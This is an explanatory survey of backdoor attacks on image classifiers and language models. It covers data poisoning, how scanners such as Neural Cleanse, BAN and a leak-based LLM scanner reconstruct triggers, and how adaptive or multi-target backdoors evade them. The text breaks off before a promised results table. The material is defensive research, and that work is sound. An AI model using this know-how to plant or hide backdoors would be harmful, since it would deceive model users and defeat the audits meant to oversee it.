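# Backdoor attacks that evade trigger detection, and how attacker capacity affects their success

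## Backdoors, triggers and the defences that look for them

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or transformation that the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Some authors call this a trojan. Research on backdoors began in 2017 with image classifiers and has since spread to audio, malware detection and language models. Defenders build scanners to detect backdoors in finished models, and attackers build backdoors that evade these scanners. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, describes the result as an arms race in which one side publishes a method that relies on an assumption about the other, and the other side soon breaks that assumption.

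### The BadNets case

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a large network took weeks of computing, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. Gu and colleagues studied how a dishonest supplier could exploit that trust.

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a network trained on clean data classified with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random sample of the training images, put a small patch in the corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. Then they retrained the network without changing its architecture. Only the patch reliably predicted the false labels, so the network learned to detect it, and they found filters in the first layer that responded to it. They repeated the attack for all 90 pairings of a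 true digit with a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some versions fell slightly. The network failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of patched images.

A second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs. When a stop sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on it, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign 90% to 94% of the time, depending on which of three stickers the researchers used. They also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Part of the backdoor survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker.

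In the stop-sign attack the sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that a backdoored classifier gives to inputs carrying the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. Two further quantities describe how well the attack works, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a test set. If f is the model, x an input with true label y, and T the operation that adds the trigger, then:

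- clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]
- attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class ]

The ASR formula counts test images that already belong to the target class as successes whether or not the trigger has any effect, so a model with no backdoor would still score about 10% on a balanced set of ten classes. Experimenters can avoid this by excluding those images.

Poisoning rates have fallen much lower since 2017. The digit attack worked with 10% of the training images altered, which Gu and colleagues thought low. *BackdoorBench* tests rates from 0.1% to 10%. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which about 100 altered examples were enough for data sets gathered from the web. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives about 0.001% of the data as enough to induce failures in a set of slides, though that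 figure covers all poisoning, not only backdoors.

A careful user tests a delivered model on held-back labelled data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. This ordinary test misses the backdoor because none of the held-back images carries the trigger. The user cannot add the trigger to the test because only the attacker knows it, and there are too many possible patches to try them all. The test does catch cruder poisoning. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier attack that made a network misclassify a whole class 99% of the time, which any validation set would have exposed.

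In BadNets, the backdoor triggered by one of the three stickers lowered average accuracy on clean signs from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. But a user would need an honestly trained network for comparison to notice the loss, and a user who relied on a supplier for the network would not have one.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can touch. Wu and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by two of them.

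In data poisoning, the attacker can alter only the training data, for example by posting doctored images where a company will later collect them. In Khaddaj and colleagues' formal description, the attacker sees a clean training set and can alter a limited number of examples, typically around 1%. The attacker chooses which examples to alter and a function that inserts the trigger and, optionally, changes the label. The victim then trains the model with an architecture and objective of their own choice. Some attackers cannot set the labels. For instance, a malware author can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus tools decide its label. An attack that leaves labels correct is called a clean-label attack, and it usually needs more poisoned examples, according to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks.

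In the other threat model, which Wu and colleagues call training-controllable, the attacker trains the model and delivers it. This attacker can change the training objective, learn the trigger and the weights together, or set weights by hand. The attacker faces few limits, though in the version Gu and colleagues describe, the user dictates the architecture and keeps the validation data private. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, trace the threat to commercial services that train models for customers. Abbasi and colleagues add tampered checkpoints in public repositories, pre-trained image encoders that pass a backdoor on to every model built from them, and single bits flipped in a device's memory. BadNets falls between the two threat models. It assumed a dishonest trainer, but its method relied almost entirely on altered data,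 so Wu and colleagues classify it as data poisoning.

The distinction matters for evasion because a scanner examines the finished model. A data poisoner affects that model only indirectly, through the victim's training on the altered examples. A supplier can add a term to the training objective that penalises what the scanner measures, run the scanner before delivery, and retrain the model if the scanner flags it. The attacks in *BackdoorBench* fit this account, since six of the 20 use a trigger that varies between inputs and five of those six need control of training. In several of the six, a trained generator makes the trigger.

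Under either threat model, the attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only class in the literature that requires the attacker to control both training and test data, and it considers poisoning of any kind hard to carry out in the real world. The incidents it documents, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from new data, and NIST describes no trigger in any of them. The evidence on backdoors comes almost entirely from researchers attacking their own models.

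### What the defences inspect

Defences differ first in what they examine. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides them into checks on training data, checks on test inputs, detection of backdoored models, and mitigation. Other surveys use similar categories under different names.

Defences that check training data for poisoned examples generally assume that the network represents them differently from clean ones internally. Activation Clustering, for example, groups the training examples by these representations and isolates the group that stands apart. NIST reports that such methods work better when the attacker has altered a large part of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. Someone who downloaded a model without its training data cannot use them.

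Run-time checks examine each input as it arrives. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) explains that one such check, STRIP, perturbs the input and measures how much the predictions vary. Perturbing a clean image makes the model less confident in its label, but a triggered image tends to keep the target class through every perturbation because the trigger overrides the rest of the picture. Unusually steady predictions are therefore suspicious. The check slows the system down and raises false alarms, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers fitted to each input can evade this kind of defence.

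Scanners check a finished model for backdoors before anyone relies on it. Some use trigger inversion, a search for an input change that makes the model misbehave as a backdoor trigger would. Neural Cleanse is the best-known of these. Others use a detector, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The defender needs examples of both kinds to train the detector, and NIST names this as the method's main limitation because it can require training thousands of models to judge one.

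Some defences try to remove backdoors without first checking whether a model has one. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, since some of them may respond to the trigger, and then briefly fine-tunes the model. Anti-Backdoor Learning acts earlier, during training, and relies on networks learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones.

| What the defence examines | What the defender needs | What comes out |
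|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data set, usually with a model trained on it | A list of suspect examples |
| Inputs at run time | The running model, usually with some clean inputs | A decision on each input |
| The finished model (scanners) | Weights or at least query access, usually a small clean data set; for a trained detector, many reference models too | A verdict on the model |
| Nothing (repair) | The weights and usually a small clean data set | An altered model |

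Defenders need scanners because repair can damage a model, and a reliable scan would let them leave clean models alone. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the defence AIBD cut the ASR to about zero at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but clean accuracy was only 3.5%, so the model was useless. Many defences also lowered clean accuracy on models that had no backdoor.

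Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, but this figure counts scanners and repair methods together. Only two of the 32 defences in *BackdoorBench*, which concentrates on removing backdoors, test whether the model as a whole is backdoored.

### Scoring a scanner with AUC

Many scanners give each model a suspicion score, and the defender picks a threshold above which a model counts as backdoored. Error rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

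Suppose a scanner gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

If the backdoored models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the clean ones score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the scanner gets every pair wrong and the AUC is 0. But the scores still separate the two groups perfectly, so a defender who treats low scores as suspicious gets an AUC of 1. Reversing the scores always turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so the information in a score depends on how far the AUC is from 0.5, in either direction. An attacker who lowers a scanner's AUC from 0.9 to 0.1 succeeds only until the defender notices and reverses the scores. Lowering it to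 0.5 is more effective, because reversing the scores then leaves the AUC unchanged.

To notice that the detector's scores are reversed, the defender needs some models already known to be backdoored or clean, and these must resemble the models the attacker is now delivering. If the attacker can make some backdoored models score high and others low, the AUC moves back towards 0.5, and simply reversing the scores does not help.

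A scanner with a good AUC can still be tiresome to use, because most of the models it flags may be clean when backdoors are rare. If ten models in a collection of 10,000 contain backdoors, a scanner whose threshold is set to catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones will flag nine backdoored models and about 500 clean ones.

### Passing a scanner by accident and by design

Abad and colleagues also ran three scanners, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, on ten models that they had poisoned themselves. The scanners detected two attacks, BadNets and AdvDoor, across several architectures. They missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, where it had successfully implanted a backdoor. On MNIST it mostly failed to implant one, so a low detection rate there is not evidence of evasion. The sample is small, but Abad and colleagues did not adapt Narcissus to these scanners. It evaded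 them because its trigger happened not to resemble what they search for.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. NIST says an evaluation should state explicitly what the attacker knows about the protections in place. An attacker can have this knowledge without controlling the training process. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of defences that assume poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network. These defences stop a broad range of attacks, but an attacker who knows the assumption can choose poisoned examples that violate it. Adap-Blend is one such attack, and it needs only poisoned data.

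Such an attacker's advantage depends on the defence, so calling a backdoor "undetectable" means little without naming the scanner. Abad and colleagues note that Adap-Blend is stealthy in the network's internal features but not in the image itself, and that the reverse is true of WaNet, which warps images slightly.

The two kinds of failure also call for different responses. If a scanner misses a fixed attack such as Narcissus, its designers can widen the search without the attack changing in response. An adaptive attacker will study the wider search and change the attack again, so the fix has to hold against attacks that do not exist yet, which is much harder to test. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defences they reviewed considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The attacks that defence papers test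 most often are still BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and in *BackdoorBench* most defences remove BadNets easily. I would therefore read a high published detection rate as a result about old attacks unless the paper shows otherwise.

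## How scanners reconstruct a trigger from an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) proposed a way to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, and most scanners that use trigger inversion still build on it. You normally have to change a large part of a photograph to make a clean network put it in a class of your choosing, but in a backdoored network a small sticker is enough to put any photograph in the attacker's chosen class. The defender can therefore look for a class that every image can reach through an unusually small change. This requires the network's weights, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power, but not the training data.

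### The search for a mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse takes each class in turn and treats it as the suspected target class. For that class it searches for a pattern Δ, which is a full image's worth of colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x at that pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel keeps its colour where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. A real sticker would need only these two values. The scanner also allows fractions because it searches by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments and so needs values that can change gradually.

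Write A(x, m, Δ) for the altered image, f for the network and y_t for the suspected class. Over the clean images x, the scanner looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ( y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ)) ) + λ · |m|

The first term is the classification loss, which falls as the network classifies more of the altered images as y_t. The second penalizes the mask's size |m|, the sum of its entries. During the search, the scanner adjusts the weight λ, which balances the two terms, so that the mask shrinks while the network still classifies more than 99% of the altered images as y_t.

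A single mask and pattern must work on all the images at once, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack computes a new change for each image. The mask for a real target class should be small because the attacker's own trigger already works on every image, so a search that works well will return a mask no larger than that trigger's. A white square of 4 × 4 pixels, for example, has a mask size of 16.

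Repeating the search for every class is slow. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, for a face-recognition network that distinguished 1,283 people. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of the rest.

### From mask sizes to a verdict

The scanner now has one mask size per class and must decide whether any of them is abnormally small. It first takes the median of the sizes. It then works out how far each size lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class with mask size s is

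index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as a target class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

A hypothetical classifier has ten classes, with mask sizes of 20, 92, 96, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100.5. The median distance from it (the MAD) is 4.5, and 4.5 × 1.4826 is about 6.7. The first class is 80.5 below the median, so its index is 80.5 / 6.7, or about 12, and the scanner flags the model. If that class's mask size were 90, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would be about 1.6 and the model would pass. In this example, the scanner flags the model if the first class's mask size is below about 87.

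Medians are useful here because a single extreme value barely moves them. If the scanner used the mean and standard deviation instead, the mask of size 20 would inflate the spread it is measured against. Its class would lie only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, and no value in a set of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They made four with the BadNets method and got the other two from the inventors of Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. The scanner also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target in two of the backdoored networks, including 23 in the network with 1,283 faces. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, or 29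 of 1,283 classes, so this many false flags is unsurprising. But the clean version of that network had none, so mask sizes do not follow a normal distribution closely.

### Where the assumptions give way

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, works on all inputs, targets one class or at most a few, and can be found by gradient descent. Wang and colleagues tested several of these assumptions themselves.

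In tests on a classifier for 43 traffic signs, detection failed when the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The mask for the target class was then as large as the masks for clean classes, as in the invented classifier with a mask size of 90. The limit depends on the size of the clean masks, so it varies with the task. The scanner still found triggers covering 39% of the image in the face-recognition network, but only up to 18% with handwritten digits.

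An attacker can also plant a separate backdoor for each of many classes. Suppose that five of the ten classes in the example had masks of 20 to 24 and the others had masks of 101, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The median would fall to 62.5, the MAD would rise to 41, and the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. In the traffic-sign classifier, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still found a smaller mask for every target class than for any clean class. A person looking at the list of sizes would have seen two groups, but the index missed them because it is built to find a few outliers.

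Some triggers work only on images from certain classes, such as stop signs. A scanner looking for a mask that moves all images to the target class may then find no small one. To find such triggers, it can search separately for each pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully on one digit classifier and left a full evaluation for later.

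They also replaced the white square with a square of random colours, to see whether a more complicated trigger would defeat gradient descent. The scanner detected it in all four networks they tried. That result is weak evidence about triggers that are not patches, and later work found the search to be less effective than it had seemed.

### A better search, and fainter triggers

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, by Tao, Shen and colleagues, traces much of the weakness to m · Δ, the product of the mask and the pattern. The effect of changing the mask at a pixel depends on the pattern there, and vice versa, so gradient descent often settles on a solution that no small step can improve but that is far from the best one. Such solutions typically contain many mask values between 0 and 0.1, which are individually negligible, but removing them all ruins the trigger. In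 one CIFAR-10 example, Neural Cleanse found a trigger that changed 725 pixels and moved 66% of the images to the chosen class, while the improved search found one that changed 39 pixels and moved 83%.

The improved search, published in 2022, replaces the mask with two variables per pixel, one for making it brighter and one for making it darker. It passes each variable through a curve that is flat at both ends, where one end means no change and the other means the largest possible change. Pixels that do not help therefore tend to settle at exactly no change, but the search can still change them later if that becomes useful.

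Tao and colleagues put this search into K-Arm, an existing scanner, and tested it on 300 models from a US government competition. Accuracy, already close to 90%, rose by only two percentage points. The gain was larger on WaNet, the attack that warps images slightly. On four published WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four, while the new search gave 2.25 to 3.15 and detected them all. No small patch can reproduce a warp, but the models had apparently learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines, which a small pattern could imitate.

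Both searches still look for a change to few pixels, but a trigger can instead change every pixel slightly. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A customer can hire a contractor to adapt CLIP to a set of classes by training only a small add-on network, and a dishonest contractor can hide a backdoor in that network. The paper's scanner caps the change at each pixel at 4/255 of the brightness range instead of penalising the number of changed pixels. It then scores each class by how often the reconstructed trigger works and how easily the search found it.

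CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same task, had an AUC of 0.495, which is no better than chance, and the method of Tao and colleagues reached 0.687. The test somewhat favoured CLIP-Inspector, because the scanner used the same cap as the main attack and the 50 classes it searched for each model always included the real target class. CLIP-Inspector assumes that the trigger is faint rather than small, which suits this threat better but may not always hold.

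### Searching the network's features

Scanners can also handle warps and other diffuse triggers by searching among the network's features instead of the image's pixels. Features are the numbers the network computes from an image just before it chooses a class, and very different changes to an image can have similar effects on them.

According to *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), BTI-DBF searches for a mask over features such that the features under the mask classify clean images correctly and the rest classify them wrongly. It attributes the rest to the backdoor, then trains a generator to alter images so that these backdoor features change a great deal and the others hardly change. Because the division does not depend on a suspected class, the scanner does not have to repeat the whole search for every class.

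Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF can fail on BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack. They trained 20 models with each of several attacks on CIFAR-10, and BTI-DBF flagged only five of the 20 BadNets models. They blame the objective, which doesn't penalize the size of the mask. Enlarging the mask improves the classification of clean images, so the search can keep enlarging it until it covers nearly every feature and leaves almost nothing to attribute to the backdoor. In one BadNets model, the mask reached 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. A size penalty like the one in Neural Cleanse reduced it to 2,259, and the corrected scanner flagged 18 of the 20 BadNets models. Attacks such as WaNet leave stronger traces in the features, so a scanner designed around them could overlook the plain patch that BadNets uses.

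Their own scanner, BAN, also tests the weights by searching for small changes that make the network misclassify as many clean images as possible. In a clean network the resulting errors spread over many classes, but in a backdoored one they concentrate in the target class, because the changes partly activate the backdoor even though no image carries a trigger. BAN combines this test with a feature mask and flags a model whose errors concentrate in one class, without reconstructing a trigger that a person could look at.

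The table shows how many of 20 models each scanner flagged in tests by Xu and colleagues. All the models were ResNet-18s. FeatureRE and Unicorn are two other scanners that search beyond the pixels. Among the attacks, Blend overlays a translucent picture, Input-Aware makes a different trigger for each image, and Bpp reduces the number of colours.

| Scanner | Clean models | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware | Bpp |
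|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Unicorn | 6 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| BTI-DBF, original | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with size penalty | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| BAN | 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

No scanner does better than Neural Cleanse on visible patches, and it raises no false alarms, but it misses every Input-Aware and Bpp model. It catches 11 of the 20 WaNet models, so its failure on all four in the earlier test by Tao and colleagues was partly due to which models they used. Xu and colleagues also test a harder case, SSDT, an attack whose trigger varies between images and works only on images from chosen classes. BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF flagged all 20 SSDT models, while Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn flagged none.

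BAN's inventors ran these tests and did not include the search by Tao and colleagues. Four of the five also worked on *SoK*, where BAN was among the scanners that missed Narcissus.

### The original trigger and the others

A scanner returns a pattern that activates the backdoor but may differ from the trigger the attacker planted. Wang and colleagues compared the two in their six networks. In the four BadNets networks, the reconstruction appeared in the same place as the planted trigger and looked roughly like it, but was usually a little smaller. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared in a different part of the image and was six to eleven times smaller. All the reconstructions still had an ASR above 97.5%.

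The mismatch did not prevent detection, but it made one of the repairs less effective. Wang and colleagues took one of the Trojan Attack networks and switched off the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. With 30% of the neurons in that layer switched off, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the original still worked on 87.3%. A defender who knew only the reconstruction would have thought the repair had succeeded. Unlearning, which retrains the network on correctly labeled images that carry the reconstructed trigger, was more effective and cut the original trigger's ASR to 3.7%.

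Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, investigated why reconstructions differ. They planted one 3 × 3 pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and ran the inversion many times from random starting points. The reconstructed triggers differed but formed a continuous region in the space of possible triggers, and many had a higher ASR than the original. The model had generalised from the one trigger it had seen, much as it generalises from training images to new ones. For instance, a model with a chequerboard trigger also responded to the same chequerboard with black and white swapped.

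Their method, MESA, tries to recover the whole region. It trains several small generators, each to produce triggers whose ASR exceeds a set threshold. An extra term in the objective rewards variety, because a generator would otherwise keep returning the same few triggers. Raising the threshold narrows the recovered region to its core. Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white triggers. The generated triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the target class and less than 5.8% for any other class, so detection was easy.

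The wider region mattered more for repair. When Qiao and colleagues unlearned a single reconstructed trigger, the original trigger's ASR afterwards ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, depending on the trigger and on random variation between runs. When they unlearned triggers drawn from the whole region, it ranged from 1.2% to 5.9%. However, MESA requires the trigger's approximate size in advance, and Qiao and colleagues tested it only on nine-pixel triggers.

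In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues define an alternative trigger as any pattern that differs from the original trigger but puts the network in the same internal state. To find such patterns, they average the network's features over clean images and, separately, over images with the original trigger. They call the difference between the two averages the "backdoor direction". They then search for a change to each image that produces the target class and also pushes the features in that direction. Before any repair, this worked on more than 90% of images in most of the models they tested.

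Abad and colleagues next repaired the models and searched for triggers again. Fine-tuning with BAN's repair method reduced the original trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, but the alternative triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of images. After another repair, which uses a clean network as a teacher, the ASR was 7% to 10% for the original trigger and 63% to 85% for the alternatives. Unlearning the original trigger brought its ASR close to chance for three of the four attacks, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective, including some computed before the repair. Unlearning the alternative triggers did not help much either, since a new search usually found others.

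The experiment does not show how much of this success is due to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute a separate change for each image and allow it to alter every pixel by up to 32/255 of the brightness range, about an eighth. Ordinary adversarial attacks of that size often succeed against networks that have no backdoor. The main text does not report the obvious control, a targeted attack on clean models. The backdoor direction does not settle the question either, because it also points towards the target class, and a change that only made an image resemble that class might push the features the same way. The results of Qiao and colleagues are older and cover only tiny triggers, but they are stronger evidence on this point because each trigger works across many images.

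Alternative triggers mostly help detection, because a scanner can succeed by finding any of them, as Neural Cleanse did with the Trojan Attack networks. But not every pattern that works is proof of a backdoor. Tao and colleagues found a pattern of 822 pixels that made a normally trained ImageNet model classify 70% of unseen loggerhead turtle images as kangaroos. Scanners therefore still need to compare results across classes or models to identify what is abnormal.

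A low attack success rate after repair shows that the known trigger no longer works, but researchers commonly report it as if the backdoor were gone. A better test would search the repaired model for new triggers and run the same search on a clean model for comparison.

### Inversion's record in TrojAI

The largest trial of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted scanners, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. Tao and colleagues took their competition models from its early rounds. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially in the later phases, when the models were larger. The main alternative was statistical analysis of the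 weights, which ran faster and did best on small models when the defender had reference models for comparison.

The paper that introduced gradient shaping, an attack designed to defeat inversion by gradient descent, reportedly credits inversion with winning 9 of 11 rounds. The final report's summary agrees with the ranking but doesn't give a count, so the figure is unconfirmed.

The scanners with this record were also more elaborate than Neural Cleanse. K-Arm repeatedly returns to the classes whose triggers are small or shrinking fast, instead of finishing the search for every class. It also makes some choices at random so that it does not drop the right class too early. This approach cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners. To handle patterns like the turtle one, Ex-Ray compares the features that a reconstructed trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish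 the two classes, and dismisses the trigger as natural if they largely coincide. Adding Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse improved accuracy by 25%. TopoTrigger reconstructs several candidate triggers and passes their shape, colour and effect to a detector trained on known clean and backdoored models. Its success therefore depends partly on that training, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

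A scanner's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. Reese and colleagues report 93% for FeatureRE, but it averaged 72.5% when Xu and colleagues ran it on three architectures. The final report also warns that ordinary training often produces "natural" trojans, which an attacker can exploit like planted ones, so a scanner may flag a model that nobody sabotaged. It calls complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

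## How scanners search language models for a trigger

Trigger inversion on images relies on changing pixels in small steps. Text has no direct equivalent, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between two others. The vocabularies are also large, often above 32,000 tokens according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). One fairly small model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases.

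Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and PEZ are partial substitutes for gradient descent. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for each token in a phrase, then runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the best one. PEZ adjusts continuous vectors and rounds them to the nearest real tokens at every step. Both make the search feasible, but a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is only a rough guide to swapping a whole token.

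The defender also may not know what misbehaviour to look for. Neural Cleanse can try each class in turn, but a language model has too many possible outputs to try them all. The attacker might want the model to produce a fixed insult, write insecure code or agree with whatever the user believes, and without a target behaviour the defender can't judge which candidate triggers are good.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

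The organisers of a 2023 NeurIPS competition made the search easier by telling entrants what the triggers would make the model write. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up and results. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, to contain 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

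The organisers scored entries in two ways. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. If Y is the set of planted triggers for a target string and X the set of submitted ones, then

recall = average over y in Y of [ the highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X ]

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, so a recall of 0.16 does not mean an entrant found 16% of the triggers. The other score used BLEU to measure how closely the model's output on the submitted strings matched the target string.

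The winning team scored 0.987 for output and 0.167 for recall. Maloyan and colleagues note that sentences sampled at random from text resembling the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall through accidental overlap. The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any of the target strings, but their recall is no evidence that they had found the planted triggers.

More computing power would probably not have helped find the planted triggers. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, it easily moved to other strings that produced the target more reliably, so a better search would have moved further away. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase and partly succeeded. One team noticed that a known trigger for one target string was a good starting point when searching for another target's trigger, even when the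 two targets had nothing in common.

### Planted triggers and other strings that work

Optimised strings can often make unpoisoned language models produce a chosen output, so finding such a string is weaker evidence of a backdoor than finding a small pattern that works on every image. GCG was developed to attack ordinary chat models. A working string therefore suggests a backdoor only if the same search does much worse on clean models, or if the string was found without searching for that output.

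Some strings activate a backdoor because they resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of a five-token trigger still activated the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a model of intermediate size, was less easily activated. The pattern did not clearly depend on model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, wherever they appeared in the prompt.

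This tolerance helps detection, as it does with images, but a defender still needs the actual trigger the attacker planted to filter it out of incoming prompts or to find out who would have used it.

The trigger may also be a meaning that many different sentences can express, such as that a certain year has arrived. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from known misbehaviour (*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, 2025). They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the misbehaviour without any trigger, then interpreted those changes by comparing them with features whose meaning they could identify. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

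### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Language models memorise some of this data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. Their scanner prompts the model 510 times, with different sampling settings, using only the text that normally precedes a user's message, including the marker that opens the user's turn. Among models with a fixed malicious response, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the base model.

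The scanner then looks for short strings that recur across similar outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It puts each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ]

A low score is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term:

- L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When the candidate is the real trigger this term is low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.
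- L_ent measures how spread out the model's predictions are. It falls when the trigger commits the model to one response. Extra penalties exclude strings that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
- L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate has been added. It falls when the trigger replaces that answer with another.

These signals appear only when the trigger is in the input, so the scanner needs candidate triggers before it can use the signals. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same limitation when it measured attention in backdoored models.

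Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries each on 24 simple questions that have different answers. If a candidate makes the model give much the same answer to all of them, the scanner flags the model. The whole process uses only forward passes, so it requires no gradients or further training, and it requires no knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed responses and none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing methods on most of these models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious response instead of the trigger, using the fact that each token of a fixed response strongly predicts the next. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to give the model a dummy backdoor, which works more readily if the model already has a backdoor, but the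 defender has to know the misbehaviour. The table shows the detection rates they report.

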